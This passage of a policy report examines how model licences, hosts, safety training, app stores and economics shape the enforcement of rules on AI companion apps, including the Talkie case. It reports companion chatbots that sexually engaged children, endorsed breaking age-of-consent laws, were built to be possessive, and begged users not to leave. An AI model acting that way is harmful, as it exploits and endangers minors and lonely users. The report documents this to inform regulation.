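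Google publishes a separate use policy for its open-weight Gemma models and refers to it in their documentation. Alibaba also has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found no mention of it in the models' documentation or licences. Most Qwen models are licensed under Apache 2.0, and they argue that its broad grant of rights rules out extra limits on use. If they are right, Alibaba's policy probably does not bind a deployer that downloaded Qwen under that licence.

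One app may be subject to several of these licences. Character.AI uses both DeepSeek's models and Llama, so Meta's rules could apply to only some of its conversations, and users would have no way of telling which.

Klyman also found that developers of open models prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. The numbers vary a lot within both groups, so the difference may not mean much. One of Klyman's explanations is that developers have less to lose from a long list of prohibitions when they cannot enforce it against individual users.

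### What a maker could do about a breach

If Meta learned that a companion app built on Llama was breaking Llama's use policy, it could declare the licence terminated and demand that the deployer stop. If the deployer refused, Meta would have to sue, most likely for copyright infringement or breach of contract.

Copyright would give Meta the stronger remedies. In the United States, a court can order an infringer to stop and can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. But these remedies are available only if copyright protects model weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that it probably does not, because weights may count as purely functional. Copyright also requires a human author, and an automated training process produces the weights. Chae and colleagues say there is no settled precedent.

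A contract claim depends less on copyright, but some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright law leaves free to copy. A contract also binds only the people who made it, so Meta would have to show that the deployer had agreed to the terms. This is easier if the deployer clicked "accept" before downloading the model than if it got the files from somebody else. Even if Meta showed this, it might struggle to prove a financial loss, since the people harmed would be the app's users.

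The most useful clause for Meta may be an indemnity, though it is not a means of stopping the app. Klyman quotes a provision in the Llama licences that requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. If a family sued Meta over a companion built on Llama, Meta could ask the deployer to pay, whether or not the deployer had broken the use policy, but it could recover only what the deployer could afford.

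Henderson and Lemley reported in December 2024 that no model maker had gone to court for damages or an injunction over its terms of use, whether against a companion app or anyone else. Makers had suspended some accounts, but that doesn't stop anyone from running a downloaded copy. Henderson and Lemley point out that makers had good opportunities to sue. Almost all licences for openly available image models such as Stable Diffusion prohibit making intimate images without consent, and many people used the models to do so. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than the models' makers, sued the owners of websites that did this.

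Klyman still expects most companies to comply with use policies, because they want to avoid legal risk. This seems right for a company like Character.AI, which has investors, lawyers and business partners, but it is less convincing for a two-person company that can release the same app again under another name.

### Hosts, intermediaries and repositories

A company that hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it can check the text and close accounts, much as OpenAI can. Partnership on AI recommends that these hosts monitor use directly and enforce their own terms. Hosts might not also enforce the model developer's terms. Klyman found little evidence that they had built tools to do so, and it would take considerable work for a host with many models because developers' policies differ. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers at the time, and Anthropic's use policy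 matched each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60% of the categories Klyman compared.

A cloud host that only rents out processors can still switch them off. This would seriously disrupt Character.AI, but the company could take its models to another host. According to AMD, Character.AI has already adapted to unfamiliar hardware once, when it moved existing workloads to the AMD processors it rents from DigitalOcean. The program that runs the models, vLLM, is open-source, so no host can withhold it. A small deployer without engineers would find such a move much harder.

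Intermediaries could do more to detect companion apps than they do. OpenRouter's classifier can already distinguish role-play from programming and identify adult content. OpenRouter says it classifies only anonymous text from users who have agreed to this, and uses the results only for overall statistics. To enforce rules with the same classifier, it would have to change those terms and check users who have not agreed. It also markets itself to role-players, and tells them they can switch models at any time without changing their setup.

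Hugging Face and other repositories have some control over a model before an app runs it. They can require an account to download it, review it before publishing it, or remove it if somebody has modified it to do harm. Removal makes a model harder to find but does not affect existing copies. Partnership on AI notes that enforcement relies on user accounts and so works better against people who upload models than against those who download them. Klyman cites research showing that Hugging Face and GitHub have struggled to enforce their own policies across thousands of models.

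A repository's operator would have little reason to remove a model like Qwen3-235B. The files are the same whether a deployer uses them for a girlfriend app or a tax advice app, and the operator can see only the download.

### Safety training and released classifiers

A maker can still influence companion apps through the model's training. Liao and colleagues tested ten models as companions. The five open-weight models behaved unsafely in 19.4% of conversations on average, compared with 22.0% for the five closed ones. The groups are too small and too varied to show that open models are safer. But two open models, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro and GLM 5.3 Flash, behaved unsafely in only 7% and 8% of conversations, so a deployer can download a model that behaves fairly well.

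The test used the models as their makers had trained them. Deployers can retrain an open-weight model and weaken its safeguards, either deliberately or by accident while making a character more convincing. Partnership on AI describes research into safeguards that are hard to remove, but says this research is at an early stage.

Makers also cannot correct mistakes in copies already in use. Alibaba can publish a better model than Qwen3-32B, the least safe in Liao and colleagues' test, but a deployer that prefers the old one can keep using it indefinitely. Makers therefore have good reason to test a model thoroughly before release. Partnership on AI suggests that they could offer a model through an API first, watch for unexpected harms, and publish the weights later.

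Deployers need to know what such tests found. About three-quarters of the models in Chae and colleagues' sample had some safety information in their documentation, but it often gave general warnings that the model may produce harmful content. It often left out how the model fails under realistic conditions that companion apps create every day, such as role-play or gradually escalating conversations.

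Some makers also release moderation classifiers that anyone can run, including Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. A deployer can use these instead of paying to build its own, and no messages need to leave its servers. They mainly target general harms, but Liao and colleagues have published the code and data for their companion-specific detector, which other developers can build on. The deployer still decides whether to run a classifier and what happens when it flags a message.

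### The case for open weights

Open-weight models can give users much more privacy. People tell companions about their marriages, illnesses and sexual fantasies, and a provider that enforces its rules strictly has to examine some of those conversations. Someone who runs both the model and the chat program at home doesn't have to share them with any company, though the model has to be much smaller than Qwen3-235B. Character.AI's users gain far less privacy, because the company still receives their messages.

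Open weights also let a deployer keep a companion consistent. When a provider retires a model, a companion may start to sound like a different person, even if the app has kept all its memories. A deployer with its own copy can keep the old model running for as long as it wants, but it may choose to replace it. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a discussion thread about a new Character.AI chat model called PipSqueak 2, with about 1,000 comments, almost all negative. One user called it "Terrible compared to the models you got rid of." Open weights protect users from losing a model they like only if they hold a copy themselves or the deployer chooses to keep it.

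There is also a good argument that a few companies should not decide what relationships adults may have with chatbots. Many adults would find Anthropic's ban on erotic chats or OpenAI's limits on flirtation patronising, and they had no say in either. With an open-weight model, they or the app they choose can set different limits.

But the freedom that lets a deployer drop the ban on erotica also lets it drop the protections for children and suicidal users. Henderson and Lemley would have legislation, rather than companies' terms, define which uses are harmful. A law could require companion apps to check users' ages or respond to suicidal messages whichever model they run on, and a regulator could enforce it against the deployer without the model maker's help.

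## How well do app stores police companion apps?

Apple and Google can remove a companion app from their stores whatever model it runs on. Both ban pornographic apps, and Apple now requires an 18+ rating for chatbots that engage users in romantic or sexual content. But in most documented cases, a store acted only after journalists, campaigners or officials pointed out the app. The largest case is Talkie, which Apple removed in November 2026 while Google continued to offer it.

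### What a store checks

Apple reviews each app and update before it appears in the App Store. The developer also answers a questionnaire about what the app contains and how often, and Apple uses the answers to assign an age rating, according to Apple's *Set an app age rating*.

Parental controls rely on this rating. If a parent limits a child's iPhone to apps rated 13+ or lower, the phone will block a companion app rated 18+, but not one whose developer's answers led to a 13+ rating. On a phone without such limits, the rating doesn't block any apps.

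Complaints can lead an app store to remove an app that is already on sale. In October 2025 Apple removed Tea and TeaOnHer, two apps for reviewing potential dates, from its store in every country. According to MacRumors' *Apple Removes Tea Dating Apps Over Privacy Violations and User Complaints* (2025), Apple cited its rules on moderation and privacy and an "excessive number of user complaints and negative reviews". Some complaints were about people sharing minors' personal information.

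Complaints work less well for companion apps. The people discussed on Tea had good reason to object, but a 13-year-old who is fond of a chatbot boyfriend doesn't want to report it, and the parents may never see the chats.

Apple can also close developers' accounts. It terminated 193,000 in 2025, according to *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026). That figure covers every kind of app, so it doesn't show how many companion app developers Apple has expelled.

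### Why a chatbot is hard to review

A companion app is harder to review than a racing game, which a reviewer can play through to see most of what a child would see. A companion's replies depend on what the user writes, and the same message can get a different answer the next time.

If one in 200 of an app's ordinary chats turns sexual, a reviewer who tries ten chats has about a 5% chance of seeing it happen, and would need about 600 chats for a 95% chance. A reviewer who deliberately flirts with the character would probably find the problem much sooner, but would also need to continue each chat for several replies, since the companions in Liao and colleagues' tests failed almost three times as often over seven replies as over one.

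The app can also change after approval. The character's instructions, the model and the filters usually sit on servers, so a deployer can turn a shy pen pal into a jealous boyfriend without sending Apple an update. The deployer may even do this by accident, because switching to a new model can alter every character in the app at once.

Apps with user-made characters are even harder to police. On Talkie, anyone can create a character and anyone else can chat with it, so an app store reviewer approves the app before most of its characters exist. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, warns that young people could come across unsuitable content on Talkie for this reason.

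### How Apple rates companions

Apple overhauled its age ratings in 2025. It told developers to count "AI assistants and chatbot functionality" when they estimate how often sensitive content appears, 9to5Mac reports. Developers had until January 31, 2026 to answer the new age-rating questions, or Apple would block their updates.

Under Apple's definitions, infrequent sexual content leads to a 13+ rating and frequent sexual content to 18+. This distinction makes sense for a game with a fixed script, but in a companion app, one user may never see sexual content while another sees it every night. Apple's definitions do not cover how to average the two.

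Apple has now removed this difficulty for romantic companions. Since November 16, 2026, developers have had to declare whether their app includes "Dating and Relationships", a category that covers dating between people and any virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content. Apps in this category are rated at least 18+, even if romantic content is rare. Developers must make the declaration when they next submit an update or change their questionnaire, and all apps must have it by January 12, 2027, according to Apple's notice, reproduced in *Apple developers are going to have to start disclosing age rating descriptors* (Sellers, 2026).

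Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* describes such a companion as a persistent character that has sexual or romantic exchanges with the user, "whether scripted or generated". The table applies Apple's definitions to five invented apps and covers only countries without their own ratings.

| Invented app | Likely Apple rating |
|---|---|
| A friend that chats about school and football | 4+ |
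| A friend that also gives tips on sleep and exercise | 9+ |
| A fantasy storyteller with frequent sword fights and an occasional sensual scene between other characters | 13+ |
| A boyfriend that flirts but never mentions sex | 18+ |
| A partner that describes sex in explicit detail | Not allowed in the App Store |

Apple is thus more permissive about romance than Anthropic, which bans erotic chats altogether. But Apple's guideline 1.1.4, which 9to5Mac quotes, bans "explicit descriptions or displays of sexual organs or activities" that are meant to arouse. A deployer can still offer explicit chats on a website.

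The 4+ rating for the football friend is the most surprising result in the table. Apple's chat category covers users messaging one another, and Apple has no category for talking to a machine or for emotional dependence. A companion that begs an eight-year-old not to leave could therefore be rated 4+, provided it isn't romantic. *Failing The Kids It Claims To Protect*, by NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, criticises the App Store's ratings of AI companions partly because the companions can foster "intense emotional dependence". The new declaration does not address that objection.

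The declaration also depends on the developer's honesty. Apple can easily check an app with "girlfriend" in its name, but it will have more trouble with a role-play app whose developer says that users start all the romance. Devices with operating systems older than version 26 use a separate scale that stops at 17+. Apple's published list for that scale does not mention companions, so it is unclear what rating a companion app will show on a child's older iPhone.

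### Apple's rule against apps that change after review

Apple revised its App Store guidelines on October 16, 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). A new guideline, 2.5.19, targets "bait-and-switch" apps, whose developers show the reviewer one purpose and unlock another after approval. Apple can remove the app and expel the developer from its developer programme, according to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026).

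The rule would clearly cover a language tutor that becomes an erotic partner a week after approval. It probably doesn't cover a deployer who switches in good faith to a new model that turns out to write more explicit replies. The rule increases the punishment for deceiving a reviewer but doesn't make the deception easier to notice, so Apple would still have to retest the app after listing it.

The same revision expanded guideline 1.2, on moderation. Apps must now prevent and remove intimate images that people make or share without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. The rule matters for companion apps that let users base a character on a photo of someone they know. Rijo reports that a developer risks removal if it fails to fix a violation after notice.

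Apple also has a rule that could help it find out which model an app uses. *Apple updates App Store rules on data use* (Sifaoui, 2025) explains that since November 2025 developers who share personal data with third parties have had to disclose clearly where it goes. For a wrapper, those third parties include the model provider or intermediary. Apple could ask for that company's name during review and tell the provider if it removes the app.

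### Google Play's rules

Google introduced a policy on AI-generated content for Play, its Android app store, in early 2024. It required chatbot apps to let users report offensive output within the app, and required developers to prevent their apps from generating content that Google prohibits. A report button helps when a reply shocks the user but, like complaints to Apple, does little when the user is too young for the conversation and enjoys it.

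Google Play also gets its age ratings from a questionnaire, run by the International Age Rating Coalition. The system converts one set of answers into a separate rating for each region, according to that region's standards.

### What investigators found on Talkie

ABC News, the Australian public broadcaster, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, published a joint investigation of Talkie in late November 2026. Parents in Australia and the United States told them about sexually inappropriate and abusive conversations between their children and Talkie's characters, Prokerala reports.

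The Herald Sun, an Australian newspaper, had already collected similar accounts, which the Australian Psychological Society reproduces in *APS in Herald Sun*. A mother said that a character had encouraged her 13-year-old daughter to "shower" with it and suggested that she upload pictures of herself. A teacher described a boy in grade five who came to school distraught because his mother had deleted "his girlfriend" by removing Talkie from his iPad. The app also suggests replies that steer the chat towards flirting, so a child can end up in a romantic conversation without writing any of the messages.

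Such accounts show that these things happened, but not how often. The best figure on children's use comes from an eSafety Commissioner survey. *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the survey found around 50,000 Australians aged 10 to 17 had used Talkie. That is roughly 2% of the age group. The figure includes children who tried the app only once, and it doesn't show whether they got it from Apple, Google or the website.

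The investigators also obtained documents from MiniMax, Talkie's owner, one of which included the aim to "continuously deepen emotional bonds" with users. MiniMax told its engineers to penalise chatbots in testing if they could not keep a conversation going. Code it had published on GitHub contained instructions for characters to be "close, protective, and possessive". MiniMax did not respond to ABC's requests for comment.

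These documents are stronger evidence of what MiniMax intended than the parents' accounts, because they describe the design of the whole product. They also concern behaviour that Apple's age ratings don't cover. Apple told the investigators that it had removed Talkie for sexual content. If MiniMax got rid of the sexual content but kept the possessive characters, it is unclear which of Apple's rules the app would break.

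The investigation also examined privacy. Talkie told users that their chats were private, but two patents held by MiniMax subsidiaries describe ways to train models on such conversations. The patents do not show that the companies used these methods. Two of MiniMax's business partners had publicly claimed that its models were trained on Talkie conversations, but both denied this and withdrew the claims when ABC asked about them. Canva, whose subsidiary offers one of MiniMax's video models, said MiniMax had confirmed that its video models were not trained on Talkie chats. The statement did not cover MiniMax's language models.

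### When did Apple remove Talkie?

Apple most likely removed Talkie on Wednesday, November 18, a week before the investigation came out. Faisal reports that CompanionHunt, a site that tracks companion apps, recorded the app disappearing between November 17 and 18 from all 51 national App Stores that had carried it.

Some reports imply a later date. AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store* (2026), published on Thursday, November 26, dates the removal to "Wednesday", which most readers would take to mean November 25. The Reuters story in The Express Tribune, also from November 26, dates it to "this week", after the media reports.

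November 18 was also a Wednesday, though, so Apple's statement fits the tracking data. The earlier date also fits Prokerala's account, in which Apple removed Talkie before the reporters published but only after they had asked Apple for comment. This matters in judging Apple, because it means the company did not wait for bad publicity before acting.

### What the removal changed

Talkie's listing disappeared from the App Store, but the website and copies already on iPhones kept working, so a child who was talking to a character on November 17 could continue on November 19. MiniMax could still make the characters better or worse because they run on its servers.

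Android users could still install Talkie. Google Play listed it on November 24, the day before the reports came out, with more than 50 million downloads. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store* that the American listing was still there on November 28, rated "Teen" (13 and older).

The Express Tribune and Prokerala both report an 18+ rating for Talkie on Google Play. The reports are probably all correct, because they describe listings in different countries. The investigators worked in Australia and Britain, where Google Play shows different ratings than in the United States. An American parent who allowed only apps for teenagers would therefore not have blocked Talkie on an Android phone, but the same setting on an iPhone would have blocked it.

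Even where Talkie was rated 18+, MiniMax let users sign up at 14 or 16, depending on the country. Younger children could join by lying, because users reported their own age. Apple could have noticed the mismatch by comparing the age rating on the store page with the minimum age on the sign-up page, without testing any characters.

Apple also removed Talkie in 2024, over objectionable content made by users, but the app returned in 2025 when MiniMax launched a new version. Chen's *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store* describes what appears to be the same 2024 removal and attributes it to unspecified "technical reasons". Google Play kept the app then too. On November 28, 2026, Kowalski still described Talkie as pulled from the App Store worldwide.

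### Apps that the stores failed to find

A bad app can stay in a store because the store hasn't found it, because the store knows about it and leaves it up, or because the rules allow it. Better testing would help only with undetected apps.

The clearest evidence of poor detection comes from "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. These apps go through the same review as companion apps, and their developers have the same reason to hide what the apps do. In 2024 Apple removed three of them only after 404 Media sent it links to the apps and their advertisements. 404 Media concluded that Apple had been unable to find them itself.

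Detection was still poor in 2026. Android Authority's *Google and Apple hosted dozens of AI "nudify" apps despite platform policies* describes an investigation that found dozens of nudify and face-swap apps in the two companies' stores. The companies removed many of them after the investigators published their results, but several remained available.

Some developers never advertise that their apps can make explicit deepfakes. Digital Trends' *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* cites research in which many seemingly ordinary face-swap apps could produce them, often with few or no safeguards. A reviewer who read the description and tested an innocuous face swap would approve such an app.

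Outsiders have also found misrated companion apps. Two child safety groups, Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action, searched the App Store for 24 hours and found more than 200 apps rated suitable for children, some as young as four, despite worrying content or features. My Mobile India reports that these included AI girlfriend apps, apps for chatting with strangers, and games with sexual or violent themes.

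The groups were looking for bad examples, so their count does not show what share of apps have the wrong rating. It also does not show how many of the 200 were companion apps. It does show that a small team could find many wrongly rated apps in a day, and Apple could do the same every week. The groups asked Apple to have third parties review apps and verify the ratings.

The best-designed study of companion apps specifically is the one by the university researchers who counted almost 500 in the stores. They chose 30 for close review, using a stratified sample, which means that they divided the apps into groups and drew some from each. Indicator reports what the 30 apps allowed:

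- 19 could generate images, and nine could generate explicit ones.
- 14 let users upload a picture of a real person as the basis for a companion.
- Three let users upload a recording of a voice.

Apple bans graphic sexual content from its store at every age rating, so an iPhone app that made such images would break its rules. But the 30 apps came from both stores, and an image can be explicit without meeting Apple's definition of graphic. The nine apps that could make explicit images therefore merit a closer look, but they aren't proven violations. Because the sample was small and stratified, the 30% rate may not hold for all companion apps.

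The researchers found almost 150 advertisements on Meta's platforms for AI avatars that look like "someone you know" or "someone you shouldn't". Linky AI, which has over 10 million downloads on Google Play, advertised digital girlfriends that look like "a friend, colleague, or ex". A developer that describes its app carefully to Apple or Google still has to tell customers what it can do, so the stores could learn a lot by reading advertisements, which is how 404 Media found the three apps in 2024.

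### Apps that the stores knew about

Apple knew about Talkie long before November 2026. In February 2024, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, warned in its privacy guide that it had easily found "pretty sketchy content" on the app. Apple then removed Talkie and later accepted the 2025 version. Its reviewers knew, or could have looked up, why Apple had removed the old one, which was a reason to test the app more often than an unknown developer's. Apple has not published anything that shows whether it did.

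After November 25 Google had even less excuse for not knowing about the problem, because a large news organisation had described it and Apple had removed Talkie worldwide. Google may have looked into the app and decided that it complied with Play's rules, or it may still have been investigating three days later.

Officials have had partial success with a more formal approach. In July 2026 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, wrote to both companies demanding that they stop offering 13 apps that could make fake nudes or swap faces, eight of which were in the App Store. The companies had 28 days to respond. According to iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it*, Apple said it had removed three of the named apps and was shutting down their developers' accounts. A month later it removed two more apps, Kromix and MaskAI.

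Digital Trends reports that both companies say their policies already prohibit pornography and sexually exploitative content. Chiu's complaint, however, was about how they enforce those policies. His office also alleged that the stores profit from these apps through commissions.

Grok is the hardest case to explain as a failure of detection. In 2025 xAI added Ani, a flirtatious animated companion, to the Grok app, which Apple's App Store rated as suitable for 12-year-olds. The store listing described the app's mature or suggestive themes as infrequent or mild. Daily Citizen's *A.I. Company Releases Sexually-Explicit Chatbot*, from the conservative Christian group Focus on the Family, objected that nothing stopped a child from finding Ani and that Grok did not verify ages.

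xAI did not hide Ani from anyone. A reviewer could have opened the app and talked to it. The erotic role-play that Common Sense Media found in January 2026 seems to fall under Apple's ban on explicit sexual descriptions at any rating. Governments also criticised Grok in 2026 after people used it to create sexualised images of women and children.

Apple's new declaration requires at least an 18+ rating for an app with such a companion. The rating applies to the whole app, so xAI would have to accept it for everyone who uses Grok to check facts or write code, or move the companions into a separate app. Apple has to enforce this against a large company as well as small ones, and the January 12, 2027 deadline will be an early test.

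### Removal without a clear reason

Stores can also remove apps without showing that they broke a rule. Ex-Human, the developer of the companion app Botify, is suing Apple for removing the app. According to 9to5Mac's *Developer behind controversial AI apps sues Apple over App Store takedowns*, Apple gave "dishonest or fraudulent activity" as the reason, but Ex-Human says Apple did not identify any transaction, user activity or app behaviour that justified this. Ex-Human also alleges that Apple is withholding $500,000 of the developer's revenue.

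MIT Technology Review had already found chatbots on Botify that posed as underage celebrities and held sexually charged conversations. One, which imitated the actress Jenna Ortega as Wednesday Addams, reportedly said that age-of-consent laws were "meant to be broken". Many people would support removing an app for that, but Apple gave a different reason. Other developers cannot tell from the case whether they should check their characters or their accounts.

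Ex-Human says that its apps remain in good standing on Google Play, as Talkie did after both of its removals by Apple. These cases are weak evidence that Google is more lenient, since journalists covered them because Apple had removed an app, and then checked whether Google still had it. An app that Google had removed and Apple had kept would not appear in these stories.

Faisal reports that Talkie was the biggest of a series of companion and character apps that have left the App Store since mid-October 2026. Apple may have removed them under its revised guidelines, or some developers may have withdrawn their apps before they had to make the new declaration. The public record doesn't show whether Apple removed a given app or its developer withdrew it.

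After January 12, 2027, anyone with an iPhone will be able to check part of Apple's enforcement. Researchers could search the App Store for "AI girlfriend" and "AI boyfriend", note each app's age rating, and talk for half an hour with every companion rated below 18+. Repeating the test a month later would show which characters had changed since Apple approved them.

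## What does each company gain or lose by enforcing its rules?

The large American model providers probably earn little from companion apps, so fear of losing that income explains little about how they enforce their rules. Deployers have much more at stake, because the features that providers and stores restrict are often the ones that keep users talking and paying. A deployer that can replace its model within days also has little to fear from losing access to it.

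### How much money the apps make

According to Gadget Review, Appfigures expected users to spend over $120 million on companion apps in 2025 and found that the top 10% of the apps took 89% of the revenue. If that split held in the first half of the year, when 337 apps earned $82 million, about 34 apps shared $73 million and the rest averaged roughly $30,000 each. Most deployers are therefore too small to matter much to any provider.

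Even the largest apps don't make much money. Appfigures' *Just how Big is the Market for AI Avatars?* estimates that Character.AI's app revenue, after store fees, doubled during 2025 and passed $1 million a month in August. That is about $12 million a year, and Character.AI has agreed to pay DigitalOcean at least $10 million a year for processors. The estimate excludes revenue from outside the app stores, so the company isn't necessarily losing money. But with costs this high, it can't easily give up features that bring users back.

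### What providers earn from companions

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) explains that providers charge deployers an inference fee, usually based on how much text the model takes in and produces. A user who sends twice as many messages therefore brings the provider about twice as much income, which gives the provider some interest in long conversations.

Providers earn very little per message, though. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play used almost as many tokens on OpenRouter as programming, but mostly on cheap models. At the average prices they recorded, a request and reply of typical Character.AI length would cost about 0.2 cents on DeepSeek V3 and 1.1 cents on Claude Sonnet 4.

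Role-play also matters much more to some providers than to others. On OpenRouter, programming and technology made up over 80% of the use of Anthropic's models, and role-play made up very little. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the use of DeepSeek's models. Role-play and casual chat fell significantly as a share of the use of OpenAI's models during 2025.

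OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but other figures also suggest that Anthropic earns little from companion apps. According to PitchBook (2026), businesses provide 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and more than 1,000 customers have contracts above $1 million a year, which together bring in over $1 billion. If companion apps had spent half of their $120 million on Claude, Anthropic would have received $60 million, less than 6% of what those large customers bring in. The true figure is surely far lower, since Claude is expensive for long chats and Anthropic bans erotic ones. Anthropic also doesn't depend heavily on any one customer. According to the research firm Sacra, none accounted for more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

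DeepSeek could lose a larger share of its business by enforcing its ban on sexual chatbots, but the sums were modest in 2025. Its models handled 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in 13 months, which would be worth about $5.7 million at DeepSeek V3's average price. That figure covers all uses but excludes DeepSeek's direct API sales, and some of the money may have gone to other companies that host its open-weight models.

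### What it costs to check

Human review can easily cost more than a provider earns from the chats. For a rough estimate, suppose each of the 1 million companion chats in the earlier example has 20 exchanges of the size typical for Character.AI, and reviewers cost $40 an hour and spend three minutes on each flagged chat.

| | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens | $0.39 | $1.94 |
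| Income from 1 million chats | $45,000 | $223,000 |
| Cost of review if the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chats | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Cost of review if it wrongly flags 9% | $182,000 | $182,000 |

With the less accurate classifier, reading every flagged chat would cost four times what the cheaper model earns and most of what the more expensive one earns, so a provider that sells cheap tokens cannot afford to police companion apps this way.

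But a provider can identify bad apps without reading every flagged chat. A random 1% of the flags from the less accurate classifier would be about 900 chats, which reviewers could read in 45 hours for $1,800. That sample would miss most of the individual users in trouble, but it would probably expose an app whose characters routinely break the rules. Providers can therefore afford to review deployers even if reviewing every chat would cost too much.

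### What the stores earn

Apple and Google have long charged a standard commission of 30% on in-app purchases, and 15% for smaller developers and many subscriptions, though both now charge other rates in some countries. On $120 million of spending, the two stores together would collect $18 million to $36 million a year. Apple's annual revenue is hundreds of billions of dollars, so the commission it would lose by removing every companion app would be negligible.

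The stores may earn even less from some of the biggest apps. MiniMax paid app stores and other distributors $0.8 million in commission in 2024, about 11% of what users spent in its consumer apps. The rate is probably this low because some users paid outside the stores. Advertising brought Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye, another $14.6 million, and stores don't normally take a commission on advertising. Even if all $0.8 million came from these two apps, it was only about 4% of their revenue, so Apple gave up very little when it removed Talkie.

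Commissions give the app stores some reason to tolerate bad apps, but commissions from companion apps seem too small to explain weak enforcement. More likely reasons are the cost of repeatedly testing thousands of apps and the risk that removing one will lead to a lawsuit like Ex-Human's.

### Why deployers resist the rules

How a deployer earns its money affects which rules it would most like to break. An app that relies on advertising earns more the longer people stay, even if they never pay. MiniMax's consumer apps averaged 19.1 million monthly users in 2024, of whom about 650,000, or roughly 3%, paid. The company therefore depended mainly on the attention of people who paid nothing, and a character that made it easy for them to end a conversation would have reduced its revenue.

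Subscriptions create a different incentive. Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and sends 100 messages a day. At the 2025 prices above, the deployer would pay nearly $7 a month to serve that user with DeepSeek V3 and $33 with Claude Sonnet 4. The deployer would earn most from a subscriber who chats a little every day but would hate to cancel. So it has less reason to prolong each chat, and more reason to encourage attachment and to reserve romance for people who pay. It also has a strong reason to choose the cheaper model, whatever rules come with it.

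Deployers that restrict their characters also risk losing existing users. In July 2026 China banned intimate relationships between companions and minors, and ordered platforms to curb emotional dependency. ByteDance and Alibaba disabled humanlike agents in their apps in response, according to The Express Tribune, and Chinese users who had become attached to characters protested widely. Both companies have large businesses elsewhere, so a company that sells only companions would find it much harder to switch them off.

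Deployers have a financial reason to adopt some safety measures, since parents won't buy a toy they distrust and an app that shocks its users will lose some of them. Providers mainly need to enforce the rules that deployers would break if nobody checked.

### When is it worth obeying?

A deployer that cares only about money will obey a rule if the profit it gives up by obeying is smaller than the expected penalty for breaking it. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught:

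*forgone profit < chance of being caught × loss if caught*

Suppose a romantic companion app could make an extra $200,000 a year by breaking its provider's rule against characters begging users to stay. The provider has a 5% chance of catching the app each year, and losing access to the model would cost the app $500,000. The expected penalty is $25,000, so the app comes out $175,000 ahead by breaking the rule. Obeying is more profitable only if the chance of being caught is above 40%, because 40% of $500,000 is $200,000.

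| Loss if caught | Expected penalty at a 5% chance | Obeying pays if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $2,500 | Never |
| $250,000 | $12,500 | 80% |
| $500,000 | $25,000 | 40% |
| $2 million | $100,000 | 10% |
| $4 million | $200,000 | 5% |

A provider could make obeying worthwhile by catching eight times as many offenders or by making the loss eight times as large. Catching more offenders is expensive, and the provider has little control over the size of the loss because it can take away only its own model. An app store can often impose a bigger loss, because a deployer can replace a model more easily than it can replace the App Store on an iPhone.

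The provider can also reduce what the deployer gains from breaking the rule. If training and filters stopped 90% of the begging, the extra profit might fall to $20,000, less than the expected penalty of $25,000. The deployer would then obey even though the provider still caught only one offender in 20.

If a first offence brings only a warning, the deployer loses nothing by breaking the rule until the warning arrives. At a 5% chance of being caught each year, that takes 20 years on average. Warnings are fair to developers who misread a vague rule, but they deter violations only if the provider finds offenders quickly.

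Many real deployers are less calculating than this. Many would refuse to exploit lonely people at any price, and others have never read the rules. The people running a company may also fear a scandal or a lawsuit more than losing access to an AI model. The economic model is most useful for predicting what the deployers that worry regulators most will do, because those deployers decide by weighing up the money.

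### What happens when changing models is cheap?

If the deployer could move to another model in a weekend, being caught might cost it only $50,000 in engineering work and lost subscriptions. It would then profit from breaking the rule even if the provider caught it every year. FoloToy, for example, already offered customers a choice of models when OpenAI suspended the company.

OpenRouter customers seem to change models readily. Aubakirova and colleagues describe "low switching friction", and even the most loyal groups of new users they highlight, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, had shrunk to about 40% of their original size by the fifth month. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that open models from Chinese companies went from about 2% of usage in mid-2025 to more than 50% in 2026. The 2% looks too low, since Aubakirova and colleagues report an average of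 13% for the year to November 2025, but both sources show a rapid change. Some of that change came from new customers, not switching. OpenRouter also attracts people who like to try different models, so an app with a carefully tuned character may be slower to switch.

A provider has more power over a deployer when its model is clearly better for the deployer's business. GPT-5.1 increased the share of Tolan's users who returned the next day, so losing it could cost Portola far more than the engineering work of moving to a competitor. As cheaper models improve, that advantage shrinks and losing access does less harm.

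Strict enforcement can also drive a deployer away before the provider catches it breaking the rules. Suppose the provider's model earns the deployer $100,000 a year more than the next best one, but following the provider's rules costs it $200,000. The deployer would earn more by leaving, even if the provider caught every offender. The provider would then have no violations on record, while the same characters kept begging users to stay, possibly on a less safe model. The coordinated bans that OpenAI now expects from intermediaries would not affect a deployer that leaves voluntarily for an open-weight model.

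### Companies that own both the model and the companion

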